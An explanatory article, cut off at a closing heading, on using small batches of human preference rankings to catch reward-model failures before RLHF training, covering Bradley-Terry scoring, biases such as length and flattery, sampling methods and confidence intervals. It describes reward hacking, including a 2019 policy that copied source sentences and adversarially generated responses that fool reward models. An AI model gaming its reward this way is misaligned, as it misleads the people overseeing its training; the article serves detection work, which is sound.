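# Using small batches of human preference rankings to find reward-model failures before full-scale training

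## Reward models, their failures, and what a small batch of rankings can test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to those comparisons. It gives each response a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers then train the language model that writes the responses, called the policy, to write responses that score higher. The reward model replaces human judges because training requires far more judgments than people could supply.

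A reward model that scores long answers too high will push the policy toward long answers even when people don't want them, and developers may find this out only after they have paid for the labels and the training run. A pilot batch is an earlier and cheaper check. Before full-scale labelling or training, human annotators rank a few dozen to a few hundred pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt. If the reward model's scores differ from the annotators' rankings in some pattern, the team can investigate while changes are still inexpensive.

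### From rankings to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the process into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small layer added on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the finished text into a single number.

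Annotators never supply that number. They only choose, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the choices to scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted outcome is that 73 annotators in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives 95.

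Training compares the prediction with the annotator's choice. The penalty for each pair, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, so repeated choices of B would shrink the gap between the scores and eventually reverse it.

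The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both does not change it, so a team can compare the scores of two responses to the same prompt but can learn little from one score alone. Even a reward model with exactly the right probabilities would disagree with the annotator on about 27 of every 100 pairs where it gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, so some disagreement is normal and not every case is a fault.

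The formula also assumes that preferences fit on one scale. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert points out that people's preferences shift with context and framing, and that when the choice is complex, people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model still has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one score.

### Training the policy on the score

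*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Annotators picked the best of four responses instead of the better of two, so the formula was extended to make the probability of choosing a response e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. The policy then generated responses, the trained reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This training used two million responses, scored by a reward model trained on at most 60,000 human choices.

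The quantity that the policy maximised was not quite the reward model's score:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the policy now gives to its response, ρ is the probability that the original language model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the deduction, known as the KL penalty. If training has made a response twenty times likelier, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the value used for news summaries, the penalty deducts 0.3 from the reward, on a scale where the original model's responses have a standard deviation of 1. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text that annotators had judged. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without it, using an automatic sentiment classifier to supply the reward, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

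### Systematic failures and reward hacking

A systematic failure is an error that the reward model makes repeatedly on responses that share a describable feature. The common ones are easy to state:

- Length: the longer response scores higher even when the extra text adds nothing.
- Formatting: headings, bullet points and bold type raise the score of the same content.
- Flattery: praising the user, or agreeing with the user's mistake, raises the score.
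- Confident tone: an assured wrong answer outscores a hedged right one.
- Invented detail: made-up names, figures or citations score as though they were thoroughness.

*C2* (2026) states that reward models that output a single number are sensitive to superficial features and generalise poorly outside their training domain. The size of each bias varies between reward models, so a team has to measure it on its own model.

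Reward hacking means that a policy gains reward through a flaw in the reward model without becoming better by human judgment. It requires no intention, because training makes whatever scored well more likely. The systematic failure exists in the reward model before policy training begins, and reward hacking can happen once a policy trains against it. Some flaws never matter because no policy produces the responses that trigger them. Others are triggered by responses that are rare in ordinary text and become common only when training rewards them, so a pilot batch that shows no failures cannot rule them out.

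### Where learned reward models remain in use

By 2026, much of the reinforcement learning done on language models uses no learned reward model. When a program can check a maths answer or run tests on code, developers can use the result as the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls this kind of training the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rule-based rewards as inexpensive, interpretable and less open to reward hacking. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) treats training with rewards from such checks, or from rubrics (written lists of grading criteria), as a standard stage.

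Rules run out where quality is a matter of judgment. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, notes that rule-based rewards cover only what a deterministic rule can express, and its developers combine them with two sorts of learned reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives a clear picture of the division of labour:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following, code | Rule-based checkers |
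| Science and mathematics | Model-based verifiers |
| Tasks with no checkable answer | A reward model trained on preference pairs |
| Research reports | A language-model judge with a rubric |

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) likewise reports both verifiable rewards and RLHF in the training of its larger model.

The learned reward models in these systems are often generative: they write an assessment before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and lower the risk of reward hacking. In the experiments of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models that output only a score did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but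 generative models improved much more with size. Length is still a problem, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* adjusts the reward for it and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality, partly to hold down computing costs.

Language-model judges don't need preference training. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes how developers instead prompt a strong model to score or compare responses, sometimes against a rubric that another model wrote. *C2* warns that most of this work assumes the rubric is correct and overlooks rubrics that are incomplete or misleading. A pilot batch is as useful for testing these judges as for testing a classic reward model, because it only requires a system that picks one response over another.

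### What a pilot can save, and two ways to run one

Labelling is the more visible expense. Lambert says in a lecture that a typical contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, and that much of the data in the first batches is thrown away while the buyer narrows its goals and methods. Ziegler and colleagues note that their label counts understate the human work, since annotators also answer quality-control questions and the researchers discard the data of poor annotators. On a short project, this overhead can take more work than the labels themselves.

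Training the policy also takes computing power, and working out what went wrong takes time. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels for their summaries while the policy was training, and they often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. They came to favour working in batches: collecting labels, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, then collecting labels again. A pilot fits naturally between training the reward model and training the policy.

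Suppose a team has three annotators rank each of 240 response pairs, which gives 720 judgments. If the team already has a reward model, either downloaded or left over from an earlier project, it can use the model to score the pairs and compare the scores with the new rankings. This check mainly helps the team avoid training a policy against a faulty reward model. The pairs must be absent from the reward model's training data, because otherwise agreement may only reflect memorization.

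A team without a reward model can train a rough one on part of the first batch, score the held-out pairs with it, and read the responses it scores highest to see what it has learned. This mainly protects the labelling budget. If the model has learned little except to score longer responses higher, the team may need to change the instructions or the choice of pairs before buying tens of thousands more labels.

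The rough model will be poor, so the team can learn only a limited amount from its mistakes. In the 2019 experiments, 5,000 human choices were enough to teach GPT-2 a style of writing, and results mostly worsened with fewer. For summaries, the automatic quality scores kept improving up to 60,000 choices. A reward model trained on 240 pairs cannot learn to spot a subtle factual error, so the team can't judge the labels by its failure to do so. A strong preference for longer responses is more informative, because it means that length predicted the annotators' choices well enough for the model to learn it from a few hundred examples. The team should then find out whether the longer responses in the batch really were better.

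### Two failures from 2019

Ziegler and colleagues reported two failures in their own work that make good test cases for a pilot. Both involved a model that is tiny by present standards, but neither depended on the model being small.

One failure came from a coding error. The policy was learning to continue passages of fiction in a positive, happy tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever annotators liked least. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the output stayed fluent. Annotators had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

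Fifty ranked pairs would very probably have exposed the reversed sign. Suppose that a sound reward model agrees with people on 70% of pairs. With its sign reversed, it agrees on 30%, and the chance of its agreeing on 25 or more of the 50 pairs is about 1 in 400. But the team would have had to compare the rankings with the reward as the training code delivered it. If the reversal happened after the reward model had produced its score, a team that queried the reward model separately would have found 70% agreement and gone ahead. The team would also have had to run the check after the code change. Repeating the check takes almost no work, because the rankings already exist. The researchers suggested letting any annotator halt a run, much as workers can pull a cord to stop a Toyota production line.

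OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a summarisation policy that, after training on 60,000 human choices, copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers disagreed, judging the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought annotators favoured the copied summaries because the instructions had penalised inaccuracy without mentioning copying, and because hurried annotators could save time by choosing whatever was copied.

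Whether this was reward hacking depends on whose judgment is used. The annotators judged that the policy had improved, while the researchers thought it had found a shortcut. The shortcut did produce mostly accurate summaries. The researchers rated 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on the reference summaries. The reward model predicted its annotators' preferences well, so it would probably have passed a test on a fresh batch ranked by the same people.

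Different judges would have helped. After the fact, two of the researchers labelled 100 of the queries that annotators had already answered, and the team worked out how often two people chose the same response out of four:

| Who is compared | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
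| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The figures here come from the paper's appendix, which describes the check. The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and annotators on the summaries.) On the Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other far more often than with the annotators. Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the gap is too wide to be chance. Annotators also agreed with one another somewhat more than with the researchers, which would fit a shared shortcut, but that difference is small enough to be noise. So 100 queries were enough to show that the two groups judged by different standards.

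The 100 queries were not enough to show that copying was the reason, because they all used responses from the original model, which rarely copied. OpenAI counted about 96% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries as new. A batch needed copied summaries to expose the preference, and the researchers could have taken them from a baseline that repeated the first three sentences of the text. In the final evaluation, on 1,024 items from each dataset, annotators chose that baseline over the human-written summary for 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the news articles. At that rate, annotators ranking 30 such Reddit pairs before training would have chosen the copied summary in about 29 of them, and a researcher who read the pairs would have had good reason to rewrite the instructions.

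## Choosing the prompts and response pairs to rank

As with the copied summaries of 2019, a pilot batch can expose a failure only if some of its pairs trigger it.

A team usually starts by building a large pool of prompts with several responses to each. The reward model can score the whole pool with little compute, but human rankings are expensive, so the team can generate thousands of possible pairs and pay people to rank a few hundred of them.

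### Filling the pool with the policy's own responses

The prompts should resemble the ones the policy will train on, and the responses should be sampled from that policy with the settings used in training, because those are the responses the reward model will have to score. Pairs from a public dataset, written by other models, can expose many reward-model errors that the policy would never trigger and miss some that it would.

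Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tested a version of this idea for training. From about 75,000 existing preference pairs, they picked the 2,000 whose responses were closest in style to the policy's current output and trained the reward model on those. After a round of policy training, they picked 2,000 again. They tried four selection rules. After the second round, the resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 pairs, two of the four each won 55% of comparisons and the other two won 41%.

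This is weak support because the policy was GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million parameters, and a language model judged the comparisons. A pool can also go out of date quickly. In the same experiment, only 51% to 71% of the selected prompts stayed the same between the two rounds, so a pool that matches the policy before training will match it less well afterwards.

### Random pairs measure the error rate, targeted pairs find errors

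In a random sample, every pair in the pool has the same chance of selection, so the rate at which the reward model and the annotators disagree in the sample estimates the rate in the whole pool. The team also doesn't have to guess beforehand what might be wrong. The drawback is that the sample will contain few examples of rare failures. If a failure affects 2% of pairs, 120 random pairs will contain about two or three examples, which are easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement.

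A targeted sample concentrates on pairs that seem likely to contain failures. The team sees more of them, but the raw count overstates how common they are in the pool. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a standard form of it, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ (eᵢ / qᵢ)

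N is the number of pairs in the pool, and the sum covers the pairs that annotators ranked. For each ranked pair, eᵢ is 1 if the reward model gives the annotators' preferred response the lower score and 0 if it gives it the higher score, and qᵢ is the team's probability of selecting that pair. A pair with a 1 in 18 chance of selection counts as 18 pairs because it represents itself and 17 others that nobody ranked.

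Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs, and in 100 of them one response is much longer than the other. The team ranks 50 pairs of each kind:

| Kind of pair | In the pool | Ranked | Disagreements | Each counts as | Weighted disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar length | 900 | 50 | 10 | 18 | 180 |
| Very different length | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |

The raw disagreement rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The weighted rate is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%.

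Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples, no matter how the team divides the pool into groups and allocates the labels, as long as every group gets at least one label and pairs are chosen at random within each group. Picking the most interesting pairs by hand makes the selection probabilities unknown. If the team ranks only the 50 pairs with the largest length difference, all other pairs have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

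Very small selection probabilities cause a different problem. In a pool of 1,000, a pair with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 pairs, so a single disagreement moves the estimate by 50 percentage points. Liu and colleagues adapted an earlier method that sets each item's selection probability from a smaller model's uncertainty, and it did no better than uniform random sampling on their four benchmarks. They attribute this to items on which the smaller model was confident and the larger one was not, because these had low probabilities and therefore huge weights. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate estimates from selective labelling, so the problem may depend on the task.

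Liu and colleagues avoided it by sorting items into groups and giving every item in a group the same weight. With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels to reach the same precision. But the test questions had known correct answers, so the results don't show how well the method works when annotators disagree.

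They divide the labels by Neyman allocation, a classical rule that gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. For a disagreement rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example above, the similar-length group gets 900 × 0.40 = 360 and the other group gets 100 × 0.49 = 49, so the best division of 100 labels for estimating the overall rate is 88 and 12. However, 12 pairs are too few to learn much about length. A team that wants to estimate the rate and also find the failures needs to pay for a sample suited to each.

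### Where to look for targeted pairs

One good source of pairs is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses to a prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. The team pairs this winner with an ordinary response to the same prompt. Errors in scoring the winners are especially harmful because training will push the policy toward similar responses. These errors are also more likely, since a score reflects both the quality of the response and the reward model's error, and choosing the highest score favours responses that the model overrates. If annotators prefer the winners only about half the time, the highest scores don't predict which responses people prefer.

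The team can also look for pairs on which two reward models disagree, since one of the models must be wrong about the annotators' preference. If each model agrees with annotators on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, the two will disagree with each other on 42% of pairs. The team's own model will be wrong on half of those, compared with 30% of the whole pool. A language-model judge can replace the second reward model.

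This method misses failures that the two models share. If both overrate long answers, they will both choose the long answer, and the pair will never be selected. There is also little direct evidence that the method finds faults. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) used agreement and disagreement among classifiers to decide which items to label, and found the best classifier with upwards of 70% less labelling than the previous best method. That is encouraging for a team choosing between several reward models, but finding out what is wrong with one is a different task. The advantage of active selection over random selection can also disappear when people supply the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for simulated control tasks, and no method's active selection beat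 random selection when the labels came from a crowd of people.

Pairs that differ greatly in length or format are easier to find, because a short script can count words, headings and bullet points. The team should choose these pairs without looking at the reward model's scores. If it keeps only pairs in which the model chose the longer response, every disagreement with the human rankings will look like a length bias, even if the model wrongly prefers the shorter response just as often. The longer response may also be better for some other reason, so these pairs can suggest a length bias but can't confirm it. To confirm it, the team needs edited pairs, in which two versions of one response differ in a single feature.

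Finally, the team can take prompts from one narrow topic, such as medical questions, if mistakes there would be serious or if general prompts rarely cover it. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives some indirect support for choosing relevance over size. It found that reward models trained on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset could outperform those trained on 140,000 from a more general one. If a pilot uses only medical questions, its error rate applies only to that topic. The prompts should also vary within the topic, since sixty versions of one question about headaches test little more than a single version would.

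### Generating responses that the reward model mis-scores

These sources all depend on responses that the policy has already written, and searching by length or topic also requires guessing what is wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) introduces REFORM, which avoids both limits by using the reward model's own scores to generate responses that it scores incorrectly.

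To generate a bad response with a high score, REFORM starts with a language model trained on reversed preference labels, so that it writes the kind of answer people rejected. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, REFORM takes the five likeliest next tokens and keeps the one with the highest value of

r(text so far + token) + α log π⁻(token)

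Here r is the reward model's score, π⁻ is the probability that the reversed model gives to the token, and α controls how strongly the method favours fluent text. Scoring unfinished text is an approximation, because the reward model was trained on complete responses. To generate a good response with a low score, REFORM uses a model trained on the normal labels and steers it toward low scores. A generated response counts as a failure if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other response in the original pair.

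In the 2025 version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM on two safety datasets with random edits and a method that prompts a language model to change named attributes. REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores. It was only about as good as the alternatives at finding bad responses with high scores, which matter more for a pilot because training pushes the policy toward high scores. REFORM found more of these bad responses when it could choose from ten or more tokens, but the text became less readable.

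Language models, not people, checked whether the generated responses were still good or bad. This matters in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The reward model scores two answers that describe methods at 3.28 and 2.08, and a generated refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals at −1.21. A refusal is the safer answer, but people might reasonably dislike this one. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human preferences on the generated responses, and a pilot batch could include some. These could not be used to estimate an error rate, because they were never part of the pool.

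The researchers also used the failures to improve the reward model. They generated variants of the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss and added those that fooled the reward model to the training data with the intended labels, which made the dataset about 10% larger. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and tested it on responses with added padding or with harmful words capitalised, repeated or misspelled. The 2026 version reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although the earlier version reports a slight drop for capitalisation.

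On ordinary test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so changes this small could be noise. When Pathmanathan and Huang tried the shortcut of fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new examples, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. They also point out that REFORM finds examples of failures without explaining them, so someone still has to read the responses and work out what they have in common.

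### Near-equal or clearly unequal pairs

Two responses of similar quality are hard for people to rank reliably. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe this with a formula:

P(annotator picks the better response) = σ(k × gap)

The gap is the true difference in quality, k is the annotator's skill, and σ is the sigmoid function again. With no gap, the annotator is guessing. If k is 1 and gaps follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of correct labels depends on how widely the gaps spread:

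| Standard deviation of the gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.5% |
| 1.4 | 72.5% |
| 2.0 | 77.8% |
| 3.2 | 84.3% |

(The paper says these percentages apply to the spread in quality of single responses, but its formula gives them for the spread in the difference in quality between two responses.) Doubling the spread helps as much as doubling the annotators' skill and is usually easier.

Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and compared two ways of pairing them. Pairing the best response with the worst worked much better than pairing the two middle-ranked responses, which often failed to produce a useful reward model. Two responses drawn at random differed in score by about as much, on average, as the two middle-ranked ones, so the random part of a pilot will probably contain many near-ties.

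Other training experiments mostly favour unequal pairs too. *CoAct* (2026) describes an existing approach that instead labels the pairs whose order the model is least sure of. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules. They trained a reward model on the pairs each rule chose and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The starting model scored 0.290.

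| How the pair was chosen | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 |
| Best against worst of all candidates | +0.318 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the order | +0.297 |
| Best of four against another of the four | +0.287 |
| Two at random | +0.278 |
| Two responses likely to be strong | +0.224 |
| One small and one large model, always the same two | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as insignificant, and by that standard neither selection by uncertainty nor best-of-four clearly beat random choice. A language model supplied the labels. Shen and colleagues found less benefit from choosing contrasting responses. For reward models with a billion parameters or more, pairs with dissimilar wording did about as well as random pairs, although wording is only a rough guide to quality.

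All of these experiments test which pairs are best for training a reward model, but a pilot needs pairs that can reveal the model's mistakes. A disagreement with the reward model means little when people are nearly evenly split, and almost any reward model will rank a fluent response above gibberish. The most useful pairs are those on which the reward model is confident. A score gap of 3 implies that people will choose the higher-scoring response 95% of the time, so if they choose it only 60% of the time, the reward model is seriously wrong about those pairs. A gap of 0.1 implies about 52%, so even an even split would hardly contradict the model.

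### Comparing responses to different prompts

Another way to get larger gaps in quality is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. Some prompts get better answers than others, which adds to the variation between responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, on average, comparisons across prompts produce more accurate labels if quality has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution around each prompt's average and the annotator's accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate. In their experiments, reward models trained on these comparisons also did better, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar.

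Those experiments used another reward model to simulate the annotators. Whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice is a harder and vaguer question for a person, and the size of the quality gap may not determine whether they answer it correctly.

A pilot should compare only responses to the same prompt, unless the reward model was trained on comparisons across prompts. A reward model trained only on pairs that share a prompt doesn't have to learn how scores should compare between prompts. It could score all responses to one prompt too high relative to responses to another, which would reverse many comparisons between the two. Those reversals would look like errors, but they wouldn't affect how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

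### An invented batch of 240 pairs

From here on, we use an invented example. A team has a reward model and a policy it plans to train. The team takes prompts from its training set and has the policy write 15 responses to each. It then chooses 240 pairs of responses, each from a different prompt, and has three annotators rank every pair.

| Part of the invented batch | Pairs | How the team chooses them | Purpose |
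|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 120 | Two of the 15 responses, at random | Estimate the overall agreement rate and catch failures nobody expected |
| Top against median | 60 | The highest-scored response and the eighth-highest | Check whether people prefer what training will reward |
| Large length difference | 60 | Random pairs in which one response is at least twice as long as the other | Check whether the reward model overrates length |

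The random part has to be large because the team will use it to estimate the overall rate, and because it is the only part that doesn't depend on a guess about where the failures are. But it will contain almost no pairs that match the highest-scored response with the median one. Fifteen responses make 105 possible pairs, and only one of them matches the first response with the eighth, so the team should expect about one such pair among the 120. The team therefore needs the second part, and should report its result separately because those 60 pairs would represent less than 1% of the whole pool when weighted back to it.

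The median response is a better one to compare with the winner than the second-best or the worst. The second-best may be too similar to the winner for annotators to tell them apart, and beating the worst would prove little.

The team can combine the length pairs with the random ones to estimate the disagreement rate for the whole pool, weighting each kind of pair by its share of the pool. Suppose 15% of the pairs in the pool have a large length difference. About 18 of the 120 random pairs will have one too, so the combined set will have about 78 such pairs and 102 others. If the reward model disagrees with annotators on 50% of the 78 and 28% of the 102, the estimate for the pool is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 28%, or about 31%. Counting disagreements across all 180 pairs without weighting would give about 38%, because pairs with a large length difference are overrepresented in the combined set.

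## Deciding how many pairs and annotators are needed

The number of pairs a team needs depends on what it wants to learn. A few dozen pairs will usually show a fairly common failure at least once. Estimating the reward model's error rate to within a few percentage points takes several hundred, and detecting a small difference can take more than a thousand.

### Seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a failure makes the reward model rank the worse response higher in a share p of all pairs. A randomly chosen pair misses the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent pairs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

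1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure affects 5% of pairs, a random sample of 59 pairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A failure that affects 1% of pairs requires 299 pairs for the same chance. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same sample sizes, 60 and 300. Conversely, if 60 random pairs contain no example of a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 5% of pairs.

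Here p is the share of all pairs in which the failure changes the ranking. If 5% of pairs contain a flattering response, but flattery reverses the ranking in only half of those, p is 2.5% and the team needs 119 pairs.

One example may not be enough to recognise a failure. If a failure affects 5% of pairs, the team needs 124 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing three examples, compared with 59 pairs for one example. The 120 random pairs in the invented batch are nearly enough for this, but they have only a 70% chance of containing at least one example of a failure that affects 1% of pairs.

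A targeted sample needs fewer pairs if the team has correctly guessed where the failure is more common. If a failure affects 5% of the whole pool but 25% of the pairs with a large length difference, sampling 11 of those pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

### Estimating an error rate

If a reward model agrees with annotators on 14 of 20 pairs, the agreement rate in the sample is 70%, but the rate in the whole pool could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval suits small samples:

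[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the rate in the sample, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 out of 20, this becomes (0.700 + 0.096 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. Larger samples with the same 70% agreement give narrower intervals:

| Agreements | Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 42 of 60 | 57% to 80% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
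| 84 of 120 | 61% to 77% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

With 20 pairs, the team can't rule out that the reward model does no better than chance. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many pairs.

Researchers disagree about whether a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is good enough. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the formula for language-model evaluations, but he was writing mostly about large ones and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions.

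Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the normal-approximation formula for confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the measured accuracy is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but point out that Wilson and Bayesian intervals are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

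Later work supports using Wilson intervals on small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the simple formula's intervals consistently captured the true rate less than 95% of the time. The capture rate for Wilson intervals was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest value was 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using another common method, the bootstrap, which resamples the data, on samples of fewer than 100. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

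For 70 agreements out of 100, the simple formula gives an interval of 61% to 79%, about a percentage point from the Wilson interval. The choice of formula matters more for small subgroups and for rates near 0% or 100%. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work, there is little reason to use a simpler formula in a pilot.

For a weighted estimate, such as the 31% disagreement rate from 78 length pairs and 102 others in the previous section, the team multiplies the variance of each group's rate by the square of that group's share of the pool, then adds the results. The sum is 0.15² × 0.25/78 + 0.85² × 0.20/102, which gives a margin of plus or minus 7.6 points. The 120 random pairs alone would give a margin of about 8.3 points. Because the 60 extra length pairs barely improve the overall estimate, the team should pay for them only if it wants to measure disagreement on length pairs.

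### Detecting a difference

A team may also want to know whether people really prefer the responses that the reward model scores highest. This means testing whether a preference rate differs from one half. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of judgments needed, where δ is the preference margin:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This number gives a 90% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real margin of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

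The formula follows from how much a sample varies. Near an even split, a single judgment has a standard deviation of about 1/2, so the average of n judgments has a standard error of 1/(2√n). The test detects a difference when the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. If the true margin δ were exactly that large, random variation would put the observed rate below the threshold half the time. For 90% power, δ must be 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Setting δ equal to 3.24/(2√n) and solving for n gives the formula.

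| Share of judgments for the preferred side | δ | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 29 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |

Lee recommends first estimating δ from 30 to 100 decisive judgments, those in which the annotator picks a winner. If the estimate is about 0.05 or less, the full study will need around 1,000 judgments. A team that can't collect that many should switch to a more focused set of prompts or report that its study was too small, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

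In the worked example, people prefer one model in 28 of 50 judgments (56%), so δ, the margin over 50%, is 0.06 and the full study needs 731 judgments. But the Wilson interval for that result runs from 42% to 69%. If the true rate is 69%, about 75 judgments would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to find. A pilot of this size can usually tell a large margin from a very small one, but it can't set the size of the full study precisely.

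#### What Lee found in existing data

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments each, the median margin was 0.321, which takes 26 judgments to detect. Six of the 34 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, which takes 506 judgments to detect.

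MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, gave similar results. Across 15 pairs of models, the median margin was 0.285, which takes 32 judgments to detect. Three of the 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.037, which takes 1,878 judgments to detect.

These numbers exclude ties. The median share of ties was 11% across the Chatbot Arena comparisons and 21% among those where the margin between the models was small. At a 21% tie rate, getting 263 decisive judgments requires collecting about 333.

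Lee argues that a fixed set of prompts makes differences easier to detect. For pairs of models that appeared in both datasets, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. However, his table shows smaller margins for MT-Bench at the 10th, 25th and 50th percentiles, which would make differences harder to detect. With so few pairs of models, those gaps in margins could easily be noise. This evidence is too weak to justify giving up prompts that resemble the ones a team's policy will train on.

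#### When to divide the budget into two stages

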